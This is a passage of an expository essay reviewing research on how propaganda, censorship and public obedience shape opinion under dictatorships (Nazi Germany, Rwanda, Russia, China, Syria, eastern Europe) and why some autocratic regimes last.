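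Once the Nazis had full control, elections no longer measured opinion, so Adena and colleagues measured hostility to Jews by counting antisemitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* and deportations of Jews before 1942, which often began when a neighbour denounced someone to the police. On average, a city with a radio signal one standard deviation stronger had 21% more deportations and 22% more letters.

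But in some towns the broadcasts backfired. Many German towns had Jewish residents when the Black Death arrived in 1348, and in some of them the townspeople massacred their Jewish neighbours. Nazi radio had roughly three times its average effect in the towns where this had happened. In towns that had a medieval Jewish community but no massacre, a stronger signal was associated with 28% fewer deportations and 45% fewer letters.

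A massacre six centuries earlier is a very indirect measure of what people thought in 1935. The economists also used votes for the extreme right in 1924, and again found that radio had more effect where prejudice was already strong. The backfiring in tolerant towns suggests that radio changed some opinions. If listeners had only learned from the broadcasts that they could attack Jews without punishment, hostility in those towns might have stayed the same, but it should not have fallen. Adena and colleagues think that listeners who knew the claims were false came to think worse of the regime.

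These are effects on what people did while the broadcasts continued. They may not have lasted, since Voigtländer and Voth found no link between a town's radios and the later antisemitism of its 1930s cohort.

### Radio in Rwanda during and after the genocide

Between April and July 1994, soldiers, militias and civilians from Rwanda's Hutu majority killed at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. Hutu extremists had founded the country's most popular radio station, RTLM, the year before. Its presenters called Tutsis cockroaches, told Hutus to kill before Tutsi rebels killed them, and made clear that the government would not punish the killers.

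In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) estimated how much of the violence the station caused. Rwanda is so hilly that two villages a few miles apart can have very different reception. He mapped reception in 1,065 villages and compared it with the number of people local courts later prosecuted for violence. He compared villages within the same small district and accounted for each village's altitude and distance from the transmitter.

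Participation in the Rwandan genocide was 12 to 13% higher in villages where reception of the radio station RTLM was one standard deviation better. Reception of the much less extreme state station, Radio Rwanda, had no such effect. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 perpetrators, or 10% of the total, to RTLM. About 22,000 of them were in organised militias, including 16,000 attributed to reception in neighbouring villages. Militia members who heard the station seem to have recruited people who had not.

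In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, the political scientist Scott Straus argues that many accounts of the Rwandan genocide exaggerate the role of radio. He points out that the signal of the radio station RTLM probably didn't reach the whole country, although the killing was nationwide. Most of the killing was over by mid-May, while most of the surviving recordings of violent incitement date from after that. Straus also surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators in 15 prisons. Of the 176 who answered the question, about 85% said radio had not led them to take part, and nobody named it as the main reason. Most said that officials or groups of violent men had recruited them in person.

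The two accounts are more compatible than they appear. If radio caused 10% of the violence, 90% had other causes. A man recruited at a market by an RTLM listener would truthfully tell an interviewer that radio did not lead him to kill. Straus himself concludes that the station had a real but marginal effect, mostly by encouraging local leaders and showing them who was in charge. Perpetrators who said radio had incited them were more likely than the others to have led attacks.

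A harder objection is that Yanagizawa-Drott measured where people could hear RTLM but had no record of who listened. Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, notes that similar studies of other countries checked reception against surveys or radio subscriptions. In the median village, only a tenth of the land had reception. Danning, who worked for an American free-speech organisation, also found that reception data did not help to predict the amount of violence in villages left out of the calculation. A small but real effect could easily fail that test, because so many other things influence how violent a village is. Still, Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate that RTLM caused about 10% of the violence is less certain than it sounds.

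Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show that listeners came to hate Tutsis. RTLM also told them that they could loot their neighbours' property and that Hutus who refused to join in were traitors, and militias did kill thousands of moderate Hutus. A man could have joined an attack out of greed or fear without any change in his values, and court records can't show why he joined.

After the genocide in Rwanda, a new government used radio to promote a single national identity in place of Hutu and Tutsi. *Erasing Ethnicity?* (2019), by the economists Arthur Blouin and Sharun Mukand, compared people in places with better and worse reception. Those exposed to the government's broadcasts thought less in ethnic terms, trusted members of the other group more and were more willing to meet them face to face. Rwandans have good reason to be careful about what they say about ethnicity, so Blouin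 and Mukand relied on behaviour in experiments. They concluded that the broadcasts had changed people's attitudes and not only what they were willing to say.

The method was state propaganda, though few people would object to that result. The study is some of the best evidence that broadcasting can change something close to a value, since how much ethnicity matters to people affects how they treat their neighbours in many situations. A government with worse aims could use the same method to make ethnicity matter more.

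### Fear in Russia a year before the invasion

*Pre-war experimental evidence that Putin’s propaganda elicited strong support for military invasion* (Krishnarajan and Tolstrup, 2023) reports an online experiment with 4,144 Russians in February and March 2021, a year before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Each participant read a short invented story about either Georgia or Latvia. In the mildest version, the country changed the colour of its passports to look less Russian. In another, it made schools stop teaching Russian to Russian-speaking children, and its leaders called Russians "uncultured". In a third, it set aside money for long-range missiles near the border, and its leaders called Russians weak. Some participants also read a statement by Vladimir Putin, who either played the story down or called it a direct threat.

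Among those who read about passports, 8% supported using military force, compared with 40% of those who read about missiles. When Putin called the missiles a threat, support was 48%. The story about schools had much less effect, with 13% supporting force, or 22% with Putin's warning. With the two kinds of threat combined, support was 25% without a statement from Putin and 32% with his warning.

The jump from 8% to 40% looks mostly like a change in beliefs about danger. As with the detention law, news of a danger can raise support for a policy without changing anyone's values, so these answers don't show that participants had started to value peace less. This would also explain why the story about schools, which described an insult but no military danger, persuaded few people to support force. Participants also answered only minutes after reading a story that nobody contradicted.

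Putin's warning is harder to interpret. Participants may have assumed he knew something they didn't, in which case they were again reacting to information. Or they may have supported force because their leader seemed to want it. Krishnarajan and Tolstrup told all the participants at the end that the stories were invented. They did not question them again later, and say they can't tell whether the effect would last.

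A government planning an invasion may only need the public to accept the first few weeks. After that, it can arrest protesters, and people may feel that their country is already committed. Fear may also be easier to create than to remove. When Putin played down the threat, support for force barely changed, even among his own supporters. Krishnarajan and Tolstrup suggest that a calming message might need to be repeated more, or that some readers took it as contempt for a weak enemy.

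### Credit and blame

Governments find it harder to lie about things people can see for themselves. A viewer knows what bread costs and whether her brother has lost his job, so a report that the economy is booming may only make her distrust the channel.

Huang and Chen describe a study by Arturas Rozenas and Denis Stukal of daily economic reports on Russia's largest state television network. The study found that the network did not censor bad economic news, but tended to blame it on outside causes, such as world markets, and to credit good news to Russian politicians. Even if every fact in such reports is true, a viewer who watches for years may conclude that her government is competent and that economic problems are not its fault.

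Rozenas and Stukal studied what the network broadcast, so their evidence doesn't show what viewers believed. In a later paper, *How State-controlled Media Shapes Public Opinion?*, Rozenas, Stukal and Syunyaev treat that as an open question. They point out that a viewer judges the policy and the channel at the same time. She may trust the channel more if it praises a policy she already likes, but if it praises one she thinks has failed, she may keep her view of the policy and trust the channel less.

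Praise in the news can harm a government. In an online experiment for his doctoral thesis at Columbia University, Syunyaev showed Russians real reports from the leading state channel. Some reports of good news lowered viewers' opinions of the policy and of the government's competence, the opposite of what his model had predicted.

### Removing rival accounts

The effect of removing a rival news source is easiest to see where only some people can receive it. In 1999 Russia had one national television channel independent of the government, NTV, and about three-quarters of the population could watch it. In *Media and Political Persuasion*, Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2011) compared that year's parliamentary election results in places with and without its signal. Access to NTV cut the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points, raised the combined vote of the main opposition parties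 by 6.3 points, and lowered turnout by 3.8 points.

These effects are large for one channel, and they suggest that a government can gain a lot by silencing it. A 2009 version of the paper by Enikolopov and colleagues also used a survey that had asked people, a month before the election, how they planned to vote. Among people with the same plans, NTV viewers were more likely to vote for the opposition, which suggests that the difference did not arise only because people who disliked the government chose to watch NTV.

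Censorship can also work when it is easy to evade, if few people bother. In an 18-month experiment reported in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free tools for reaching the uncensored internet. Nearly half the students did not use them, and those who did spent almost no time on blocked foreign news sites.

Chen and Yang also offered some students rewards for answering quiz questions whose answers were on foreign news sites. These students kept reading foreign news after the rewards stopped. They learned about events that the Chinese press had not reported, trusted the government less and became more pessimistic about the economy. They passed only a little of this on to their roommates.

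The students had apparently underestimated how useful or interesting the blocked news would be. Someone who has never read an uncensored newspaper has little idea what she is missing, so a censor who blocks the news for long enough may not need to block it perfectly. The experiment shows that the students' lack of interest wasn't permanent, but it doesn't prove that censorship caused it. There was no comparison group of similar students who had grown up without censorship, and many students in free countries also ignore political news.

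Habit can keep people reading state news even when they dislike its politics. In *Demand for Online News under Government Control*, Simonov and Rao analysed Russian readers' browsing records. The average reader disliked pro-government slant but still had a strong, persistent preference for state-owned sites, mainly because other websites kept sending readers there. A government that controls how people reach the news can therefore keep readers whom its journalism would not attract.

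A crisis can revive demand for other sources of news. In April and May 2022, soon after the invasion of Ukraine, Russians downloaded tools for reaching blocked websites hundreds of thousands of times a day. The government responded by trying to block the tools and warning people that they were unsafe.

### What makes the effects large or small

Listeners' existing views affect how much a broadcast changes their opinions, and in which direction. In Krishnarajan and Tolstrup's experiment, the story about missiles increased support for force among Putin's supporters and opponents alike, but his warning clearly raised it further only among his supporters, from about 50% to 59%. Danning cites a study of Croatian villages that could pick up radio meant for Serbian listeners in neighbouring Serbia, a recent enemy. People in villages with better reception were more likely to support extreme Croatian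 nationalists.

A station's influence also depends on trust, which it can earn by reporting ordinary news. On the morning after the killing of Rwanda's president, which set off the genocide, Radio Rwanda apparently played only classical music while RTLM reported what was happening. Listeners already considered RTLM credible and were suspicious of the state station. The RTLM presenters who lied to them about Tutsis had often told them things they needed to know.

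A broadcaster has less influence on people who have other sources of news. NTV had less influence on Russians who followed other political news or knew more about politics, and more on retired people, who watched more television. RTLM seems to have had the most effect in villages where most people could not read and so had little news besides radio.

But a second source of news helps only if someone else controls it. In 2021, Krishnarajan and Tolstrup's stories had similar effects on Russians whether they got their news from television, the internet or social media. State television was the main source of news for about 65% of the population, and many of the others read websites that the government also controlled, or found their news through a search engine that favoured those websites.

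## How public obedience can turn into private belief

The Russians who supported force after reading about enemy missiles were probably reacting to a danger they took to be real. But governments also spend a great deal on messages that hardly anyone believes. Students sit through compulsory lectures on ideology and remember little, and crowds chant praise they would laugh at in private. Such propaganda can still keep a government in power by showing its strength and hiding from unhappy citizens how many others are unhappy. Over many years, it may also change citizens' views, if those who act loyal come to feel some of the loyalty they first faked.

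### Propaganda as a show of strength

Trajan's Column in Rome is thirty metres tall and celebrates the emperor's conquest of Dacia in 184 carved scenes. A person standing at its foot can make out only the lowest two spirals. The French historian Paul Veyne argued, in an essay discussed in a 2015 post on the blog *Abandoned Footnotes*, that the column displayed Trajan's greatness by its size and excess, whether or not anyone followed the story.

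Haifeng Huang's *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015) applies a similar idea to China, where university students must take political education courses. Only 8% of the students he surveyed said they studied for these courses even somewhat actively. Compared with students of similar academic standing who remembered less of the material, those who remembered more were no more satisfied with China's system of government, but they were more likely to think the regime was strong and less willing to take part in dissent.

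Students decide for themselves how much attention to pay, so the ones who remembered more may have differed in other ways. Huang avoided this problem in a later experiment, reported in *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* (2018). In April 2016 he recruited 598 people in China through a website and randomly assigned what they read. Some read no propaganda. Others read a gushing poem about the country's leader, Xi Jinping, an editorial attacking a property tycoon who had criticised him, or a report that 95% of overseas viewers had enjoyed a widely mocked television gala.

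Taken together, the three messages made people think worse of the country and more interested in moving abroad. They also reduced willingness to protest by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Huang divided the participants by education, national pride and other traits, he found no group whose opinion of the government had improved.

The messages probably did more than make participants afraid to admit that they would protest, because frightened people would also avoid criticising the government, and these participants criticised it more. Still, Huang measured what people said within minutes of reading a text, not what they would do if a march came down their street.

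The display is more forceful when citizens have to perform it themselves. The political scientist Lisa Wedeen spent two and a half years doing research in Syria under Hafiz al-Asad, who ruled from 1970 to 2000. Her *Acting “As If”* (1998) begins with a story she heard from a soldier's friend. A visiting officer ordered a regiment's soldiers to describe their dreams of the night before. One said he had seen the leader's image in the sky and climbed a ladder of fire to kiss it, and others told similar dreams. Then a soldier whom Wedeen calls M said he had seen his own mother as a prostitute in the officer's bedroom, and he was beaten and discharged.

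The officer probably didn't believe any of the dreams. In *Ambiguities after Asad* (2000), Wedeen argues that Asad's personality cult was powerful partly because it was unbelievable. The more absurd the performance, the more clearly it showed that the regime could make people obey. Syrians acted "as if" they revered Asad, and seeing others do the same could make each of them feel alone in not believing. Jokes and television comedies relieved that isolation for a while. But Wedeen thinks laughing together also reminded people that they were all obeying against their will, and the next day they obeyed again. The regime relied less on prison and torture in the 1990s, when the cult was well established.

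Wedeen's interviews with more than 100 Syrians show that many saw through Asad's cult, but they are not enough to estimate what share of the country did. She accepts that some people sincerely admired him.

A show of strength may also stop working when a government is in trouble. Yang and Zhu argue in *Twisted tongue* that crude slogans can even help protesters in a crisis. If the central government has posted slogans everywhere promising to serve the people, a crowd outside a local official's office can claim to be holding him to that promise.

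### Why a discontented country can stay quiet

In April 1989, months before communist rule collapsed across eastern Europe, the economist Timur Kuran published *Sparks and prairie fires*. The paper proposes that revolutions surprise almost everyone because of preference falsification.

In Kuran's model, a person choosing which side to support in public considers her reputation and her integrity. She ignores the effect of her choice on who governs, because one voice among millions makes almost no difference. Each side rewards its supporters, and a larger side can reward them more, but she suffers when she says something she doesn't believe. So she will join the opposition only once it reaches a certain size, which is her threshold. The more she dislikes the government, the lower her threshold.

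Suppose ten clerks work in a ministry and eight of them privately oppose the detention law. Ana and Ben would each protest if one other person were already protesting. Carla would wait for two others, and the other five opponents would wait for three, four, five, six and seven, respectively. The last two clerks like the law and will never protest. Nobody protests, because even Ana and Ben are each waiting for someone else to start.

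Then the police arrest Ana's brother, and she decides to protest even if she is alone. Ben joins her. Carla joins once two people are protesting, and the next clerk joins once there are three. Soon all eight are protesting, although only Ana has become angrier about the law.

If Carla had wanted to see three protesters before joining instead of two, Ana and Ben would have protested alone and the police could have dealt with them easily. Before the arrest, the two versions of the office look the same from outside, and a secret ballot on the law would give the same result in both. So no one, including the clerks, can tell whether the government faces a small risk or a very large one.

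Kuran describes revolutions that surprised even their leaders. In September 1977 a CIA study described Iran as an island of stability, and sixteen months later a revolution drove out the shah. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led it, had told his associates in the spring of 1978 that the shah would probably survive. Lenin, speaking in Switzerland early in 1917, predicted that his generation would die before Russia had its revolution, which began within weeks. Kuran thinks revolutionary governments so often repress and indoctrinate people who fought for them because the new leaders have just seen how fast public support can vanish.

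The clerks might stay silent even if they knew exactly how many colleagues agreed with them, because each would still be waiting for others to act. They are more likely to stay silent if they don't know. Pluralistic ignorance, a psychological term Richard Schanck introduced in 1932, occurs when most members of a group hold a view but wrongly think most of the others reject it. The Saudi husbands who underestimated each other's support for women working are an example. Pluralistic ignorance and preference falsification reinforce each other, because people who hide their views mislead their neighbours, who then have more reason to hide their own.

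A government can keep people ignorant of one another's opinions by keeping polls secret. Communist Czechoslovakia conducted polls, but the official bulletin that reported them carried a reminder to researchers that it was "not even for your friends and acquaintances", according to a source cited in Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991).

### Looking for hidden opinions

Researchers try to measure preference falsification with list experiments, like the ones about Putin's popularity, which let people reveal a view without admitting to it. LSE's *Do Russians tell the truth when they say they support the war* (2022) reports one from soon after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. When asked directly, 68% of respondents said they supported the war, but the list experiment put support at 53%. By this measure, about 15% of respondents claimed to support the war but privately did not.

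That estimate could be wrong in either direction. Some of the 15 points may come from the same undercounting that lowered Fidel Castro's apparent support among Russians. Researchers who had judged Putin's popularity mostly sincere in 2015 became much less certain after repeating their studies in 2020 and 2021, they wrote in an article for PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study the region.

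But a frightened person may not trust the list either. Carter, Carter and Schick note in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys* that direct surveys in China routinely find that over 90% of citizens support the government. Their own experiments suggest that such surveys overstate support for the Communist Party by up to 28.5 percentage points. The true gap could be larger, according to USC Dornsife, the college where they work, because many Chinese citizens worry about surveillance even when a survey uses a list.

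Even a perfect list experiment would only compare what people say with what they think at the time. If 53% of Russians sincerely supported the war, some of them may have reached that view by hearing everyone around them express support, or by expressing it themselves.

### How repeated obedience could change attitudes

In his 1989 model, Kuran treated private preferences as fixed. He later argued that preference falsification (misrepresenting in public what one wants) changes private preferences by distorting the public discussion from which people form their opinions. If everyone who objects to a detention law keeps quiet, a child may grow up without hearing any argument against it.

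Gavrilets and Richerson (2022), in *Authority matters*, add a more direct route, in which people's own behaviour changes their attitudes. Each person in their model takes an action, *x*, which is 1 if she complies with some demand and 0 if she doesn't. She also has an attitude, *y*, between 0 and 1, which measures how appropriate complying seems to her. The average action of her peers is *x̄*. An authority, such as a government or a group of elders, promotes an action *G*, and *F* measures how effective its messages are. After each round of action, her attitude changes:

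new attitude = *y* + *α*(*x* − *y*) + *β*(*x̄* − *y*) + *γ*(*G* − *y*)*F*

The first bracket moves her attitude towards what she has just done. Gavrilets and Richerson base this on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs. People can reduce this discomfort by changing the belief. The second bracket moves her attitude towards what her peers do, and the third towards what the authority wants. The weights *α*, *β* and *γ* set the strength of each influence.

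Suppose the demand is to attend a weekly rally in support of the detention law, so *G* = 1. Let *α* = 0.10, *β* = 0.10, *γ* = 0.05 and *F* = 1. Her attitude stops changing when the three influences balance, at

*y* = (0.10*x* + 0.10*x̄* + 0.05) / 0.25

| Who attends | Attitude of those who attend | Attitude of those who stay away |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 0.2 |
| Half | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Everybody | 1 | – |

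The authority's messages alone raise attitudes to 0.2 if nobody attends, but attitudes rise to 1 if everybody does. The messages have the same weight in both cases, so the extra 0.8 comes from people's own attendance and from seeing others attend.

When half attend, everyone hears the same messages and sees the same crowd, so the difference between 0.8 and 0.4 comes only from whether a person attends. That difference equals *α* divided by the sum of the weights, or 0.10 / 0.25 = 0.4. A government that believed this model would care more about attendance than about the quality of the speeches.

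### When the authority falls silent

If the messages stop, *F* falls to 0 and the third influence disappears. Attitudes then settle at

*y* = (0.10*x* + 0.10*x̄*) / 0.20

If everybody keeps attending, attitudes stay at 1. If half keep attending, attitudes fall from 0.8 to 0.75 among those who attend and from 0.4 to 0.25 among the rest. The habit of attending can therefore preserve most of the attitude after the government stops promoting it.

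Whether the habit survives depends on why people attend. In the model, each person chooses the action that gives her the highest value of

*u* = *π*(*x*) + *V*(*x*, *y*) − *k*₁(*y* − *x*)² − *k*₂(*x̄* − *x*)² − *k*₃(*G* − *x*)²*F*

Here *π* is the material gain or loss from the action and *V* is the moral satisfaction it brings. The other terms are the discomfort of acting against her own attitude, her peers and the authority. If the rally costs her *c* in lost time and brings no moral satisfaction, the formula reduces to a simple rule. She attends when

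*k*₁(2*y* − 1) + *k*₂(2*x̄* − 1) + *k*₃*F* > *c*

Suppose *c* = 0.5, *k*₁ = *k*₂ = 0.3 and *k*₃ = 1, attitudes start at 0.2, and nobody attends at first. The left side is −0.18 − 0.3 + 1 = 0.52, so everyone starts to attend, only because the authority pressures them. Their attitudes then rise each week, to 0.4, 0.55, 0.66 and so on.

If the government goes silent after five weeks, when attitudes have reached 0.81 and the left side is 0.49, everyone stays at home. If it goes silent after six weeks, when attitudes have reached 0.86 and the left side is 0.51, everyone keeps attending the rally because they think it right and because everyone else is there. An attitude that lasted like this would be value drift if it reflected what people care about, such as order or loyalty, and not just their opinion of one rally.

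But the habit is fragile. Suppose that, years later, attitudes are at 1 and a fifth of the population stops attending, perhaps because the buses have broken down. The left side falls to 0.3 + 0.18 = 0.48, and even people who fully approve of the rally no longer find it worth attending.

Gavrilets and Richerson's simulations include random errors and people who differ in how easily others influence them. In one simulation, elders urge hunters to share meat. When the elders weaken their messages, the hunters keep sharing for a while because they have come to value it, but eventually they stop. So the model doesn't predict that obedience changes attitudes permanently.

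Another simulation extends Kuran's theory of protest, with an opposition leader as the authority. Strong propaganda from the leader causes widespread protest if people's attitudes can change, but if attitudes are fixed, hardly anyone protests however strong the propaganda is. If a government's messages are as effective as the opposition's, the two together act like a single authority promoting *G* = 0.5, and protest dies down. Gavrilets and Richerson think this may explain why governments that can use severe repression still spend so much on persuasion.

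The model also predicts less preference falsification than Kuran's does. If the ministry's clerks obey for years, some will start to approve of the law, and others will want to see more protesters before they join in, so Ana's protest might attract nobody.

### Does acting loyal make people loyal?

Gavrilets and Richerson assume, without testing it, that dissonance changes attitudes. They also don't estimate the model's weights for any real population, so the model shows what could happen but not how large the effect is in practice.

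The best-known evidence on dissonance is a 1959 experiment in which the psychologists Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had students do dull tasks for an hour, then paid them to tell the next person that the tasks were fun. Students paid one dollar later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than students paid twenty dollars did. Festinger and Carlsmith reasoned that twenty dollars was a good enough excuse for lying, while students paid only one had to persuade themselves that they hadn't really lied.

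If a good excuse for complying keeps people's attitudes from changing, then fear of prison should too, because it is a good excuse. A Syrian soldier who invents a dream under orders knows why he did it. The model does not account for this, because *α* in its equation is the same whether people act freely or under threat.

More recent evidence fits the model better than it fits dissonance theory. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested a related design in 39 laboratories with about 4,900 people. Participants who wrote an essay against their own opinion moved towards the essay's position, compared with people who wrote about something neutral. But those who had a free choice about writing it did not move clearly further than those who had little choice.

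So expressing a view can change people's attitudes even when they have little choice. This may be because writing makes them think of arguments, rather than because they feel uncomfortable contradicting themselves. If so, a schoolchild who writes essays praising the leader would be more affected than a man who holds up a placard. But the experiment is weak evidence about years of obedience to a dictator, because none of the participants faced prison for refusing and their attitudes were measured soon after they wrote.

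Compulsion can also cause resentment, which the model leaves out. None of its weights can be negative, so a message either moves people towards the authority or has no effect. Huang's participants moved away from the authority when they read its crude propaganda, as German-Americans seem to have done when schools banned their language. Gavrilets and Richerson discuss people who react badly to attempts to restrict their freedom, but represent them as little affected by pressure, when someone who resents pressure may do the opposite of what it demands.

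Setting *γ* to −0.05 adds resentment to the example, because each message then repels people slightly. If half the population attends the rally, those who attend settle at 0.67 instead of 0.8, and those who stay away settle at 0 instead of 0.4. The same propaganda now leaves a gap of 0.67 between the groups, up from 0.4. In this case, the government might do better to keep holding rallies but stop sending the messages.

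### The collapse of 1989

Eastern Europe should be a favourable case for the model, because its communist governments had nearly universal outward loyalty for about forty years. In East Germany's local elections of May 1989, the ruling party's list officially won almost 99% of the vote. Officials had falsified some of the count, but most people had gone to the polls and accepted the list. Ten months later, in the country's first free national election, the party's successor won 16%.

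In *Now out of Never*, Kuran argues that east Europeans had misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of a successful uprising. They had hidden their dislike of their governments, which made the governments look invincible. Once enough people lost their fear, open opposition could grow explosively.

People had good reason to be afraid, because Soviet troops had put down revolts in East Germany in 1953 and Hungary in 1956, and had invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968. By 1989 it was becoming clear that the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, would not send them again. In the ministry example, this would be like every clerk's threshold falling at about the same time. Each time a government gave way, protest looked safer in the next country.

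Other accounts focus more on the rulers. *Legitimation from the Top to Civil Society* (1991) argues that the regimes collapsed because they lost confidence in their right to rule, once the Soviet Union no longer justified them and the theory of history behind communism had become indefensible. The historian Stephen Kotkin went further, describing 1989 as an "implosion of the communist establishment" in which organised opposition mattered little outside Poland. A review essay in The New York Review of Books called that argument stridently revisionist.

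These accounts partly explain different things. Kuran's theory explains how small protests became enormous within weeks, and the rulers' loss of confidence helps explain why most of them did not have protesters shot. Officials also had reputations to protect, so some may have been hiding their own doubts.

Kuran's theory is hard to test because it implies that revolutions will be hard to predict. Almost any collapse can look like a cascade afterwards, and a quiet country may have a great deal of hidden discontent or none. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse* (2019) uses computer simulations to test whether the theory can explain why such cascades are possible but rare. Such simulations can show that the mechanism works, but not that it caused the events of 1989.

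The events count against the simplest reading of Gavrilets and Richerson's model, in which forty years of universal obedience would have made nearly everyone a sincere supporter. The weights may have been small, or resentment may have cancelled their effect. Living standards may have mattered too. Gavrilets's *Coevolution of actions, personal norms and beliefs about others in social dilemmas* predicts that a group's long-run behaviour depends largely on material payoffs as well as the values an authority promotes. Shoppers could see that the official promises of prosperity were false.

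People also had private lives in which they did not pretend. In the model, a person sees only what her peers do. A real East German also heard what her sister said at home, and might have watched West German television. If people learn from private conversations as well as from public behaviour, a crowd at a rally will influence them less than the equation implies.

Yet East Germans kept some attitudes the system had encouraged. They abandoned the ruling party within months, but decades later they still wanted more state support than West Germans did. Older regional differences probably explain only part of that gap. East Germans had been able to rely on state support without pretending to believe in it.

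## Why some concentrated power lasts for generations

How long a government lasts limits how much it can change a population's values, because schooling and habit change them slowly. A regime that falls after eight years, for example, hasn't overseen any child's full schooling. The communist governments of eastern Europe ruled for about forty years before they fell, much longer than most autocracies last.

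### How long autocracies last

In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz identified 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. They define a regime by the rules, often unwritten, that determine which group leaders come from and who can influence them. A regime can therefore outlive its leader. When Islamic extremists killed Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, a member of his inner circle took over and the regime survived. When protests drove out the shah of Iran, clerics arrested much of the old elite, so one autocracy ended and another began.

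The median regime lasted 14 years. For military regimes, and for "personalist" ones in which a single leader has wide personal discretion, the median was only 8. In any given year, about 13% of military regimes collapsed, compared with about 2% of monarchies. If a regime has the same chance *f* of collapsing every year, then

chance of lasting *n* years = (1 − *f*)ⁿ

At these rates, 55% of monarchies would survive thirty years, compared with fewer than 2% of military regimes. Real risks change as a regime ages, so this only illustrates how quickly a moderate yearly risk adds up.

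More than half of the autocratic regimes that have broken down since the Second World War were followed by another autocracy. The median unbroken period without democracy lasted 23 or 28 years, depending on how researchers define democracy. For instance, military men or former officers governed Bolivia from 1964 to 1979, but Geddes and colleagues count three regimes in those years, each with different supporters. A Bolivian child could grow up entirely under dictatorship, even though no single regime had long to shape her values.

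### Regimes that began in revolution

Autocracies that began in social revolution have tended to last far longer than others. In a social revolution, a mass movement violently overthrows the old government, the state collapses, and the new rulers set out to transform society. *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability* (Levitsky and Way, 2022) found that only 20 of the 355 autocracies since 1900 began this way, but 71% of them survived for at least thirty years, compared with 19% of the others. The World's *Revolutions and lasting change* (2020) puts the average durations at nearly 40 years for revolutionary regimes and 15 years for the others. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for national income, growth, oil wealth and type of regime.

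Levitsky and Way think revolutionary governments last because of the wars that revolutions provoke. New revolutionary governments make powerful enemies by seizing land, attacking churches or trying to export their revolution. Seventeen of the twenty revolutions they studied led to a civil or foreign war. A war for survival discourages leaders from defecting, because defection looks like treason. It makes them build a large army and secret police, which they staff with their own former fighters. It also gives them an excuse to destroy rival parties, landowners and religious bodies that might later organise opposition.

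The resulting governments can survive enormous mistakes. Stalin purged 90% of his top military officers in 1937 and 1938, and the army never moved against him. Only two of the twenty regimes, in Bolivia and Guinea-Bissau, fell to their own militaries. Both had softened their early reforms and avoided a major war, so they never built the same defences.

According to this explanation, the regime can last if its leaders stay united, the police obey and everyone else lacks a means of organising, even if ordinary citizens never adopt the revolution's values.

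The most famous cases make such rule look more durable than it is, because regimes that lasted are easier to find and remember than those that didn't, a problem called survivorship bias. The revolutionary governments of Finland in 1918, Hungary in 1919, Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge and Afghanistan under the Taliban were all radical, and military defeat destroyed all four, although the Taliban returned to power in 2021. Someone who studied only the Soviet Union, which lasted 74 years, and Mexico's ruling party, which lasted 85, could wrongly conclude that radicalism and war reliably strengthen a regime.

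To avoid counting only the regimes that survived, Levitsky and Way also checked 219 autocratic leaders who had held power for less than a year. They found only two revolutionary governments that had collapsed early, Finland's and Hungary's. Their figures include these failures but cover only twenty cases, and war may partly have eliminated weak regimes instead of strengthening the survivors.

### Ruling by seeming competent

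Some recent autocrats have stayed in power with much less violence than earlier ones. In *Informational Autocrats*, Guriev and Treisman (2019) collected data on leaders of non-democracies who took office after 1945 and lasted at least five years. Among those who took office in the 1980s, 62% had more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28% of those who took office in the 2000s. The share who held more than a thousand political prisoners at once fell from 59% for leaders who took office in the 1970s to 16% for those who took office in the 2000s.

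These rulers hold elections, bribe or harass the media, and hide the violence they do use. Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's longtime leader, recalled that after the Tiananmen Square massacre he told China's premier how he had once dealt with students occupying schools. He cut off their water and electricity, told their parents that dysentery was about to spread, and waited.

Guriev and Treisman contrast informational autocrats with Hitler and Stalin, who tried to reshape citizens' goals and values. An informational autocrat mainly wants people to believe that he is competent, which is a factual belief that a bad enough recession can destroy. In the mathematical model in their earlier paper, *How Modern Dictators Survive*, an incompetent dictator can stay in power as long as economic shocks are not too large.

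The falling numbers leave out rulers who lost power within five years, including any who tried to rule by managing information. So the numbers don't show that managing information keeps rulers in power longer than terror does.

### What has ended such rule

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik examined how 303 authoritarian leaders lost power between 1946 and 2008, leaving out natural deaths and constitutional handovers.

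| How the leader fell | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik explains that insiders are so dangerous to a dictator because their only real protection is the threat to remove him. He needs allies to govern, but no court can make him keep his promises to them. If he takes power from them a little at a time and they hesitate, he may become too strong for them to remove, as Stalin, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi did. Stalin's rule ended with a stroke, Saddam's with a foreign invasion and Gaddafi's with an uprising.

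Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018) conclude in *Why Dictatorships Fall* that a regime crisis is especially likely after the death of a dictator who concentrated great power in his own hands. Concentrating power in one person makes military-led regimes last longer but makes party-led regimes end sooner, perhaps because a strong party could otherwise have managed the succession.

War and economic failure have ended many regimes of all kinds. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) covers more than 1,900 regimes, including democracies. Breakdowns caused by wars between states peaked around the Napoleonic wars and the end of the Second World War. Regimes were more likely to fall in poor countries and in those with slow-growing or shrinking economies, though the link was stronger in some periods than others. But a crisis doesn't bring down every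 government. Cuba's revolutionary government survived an economic catastrophe after it lost Soviet support.

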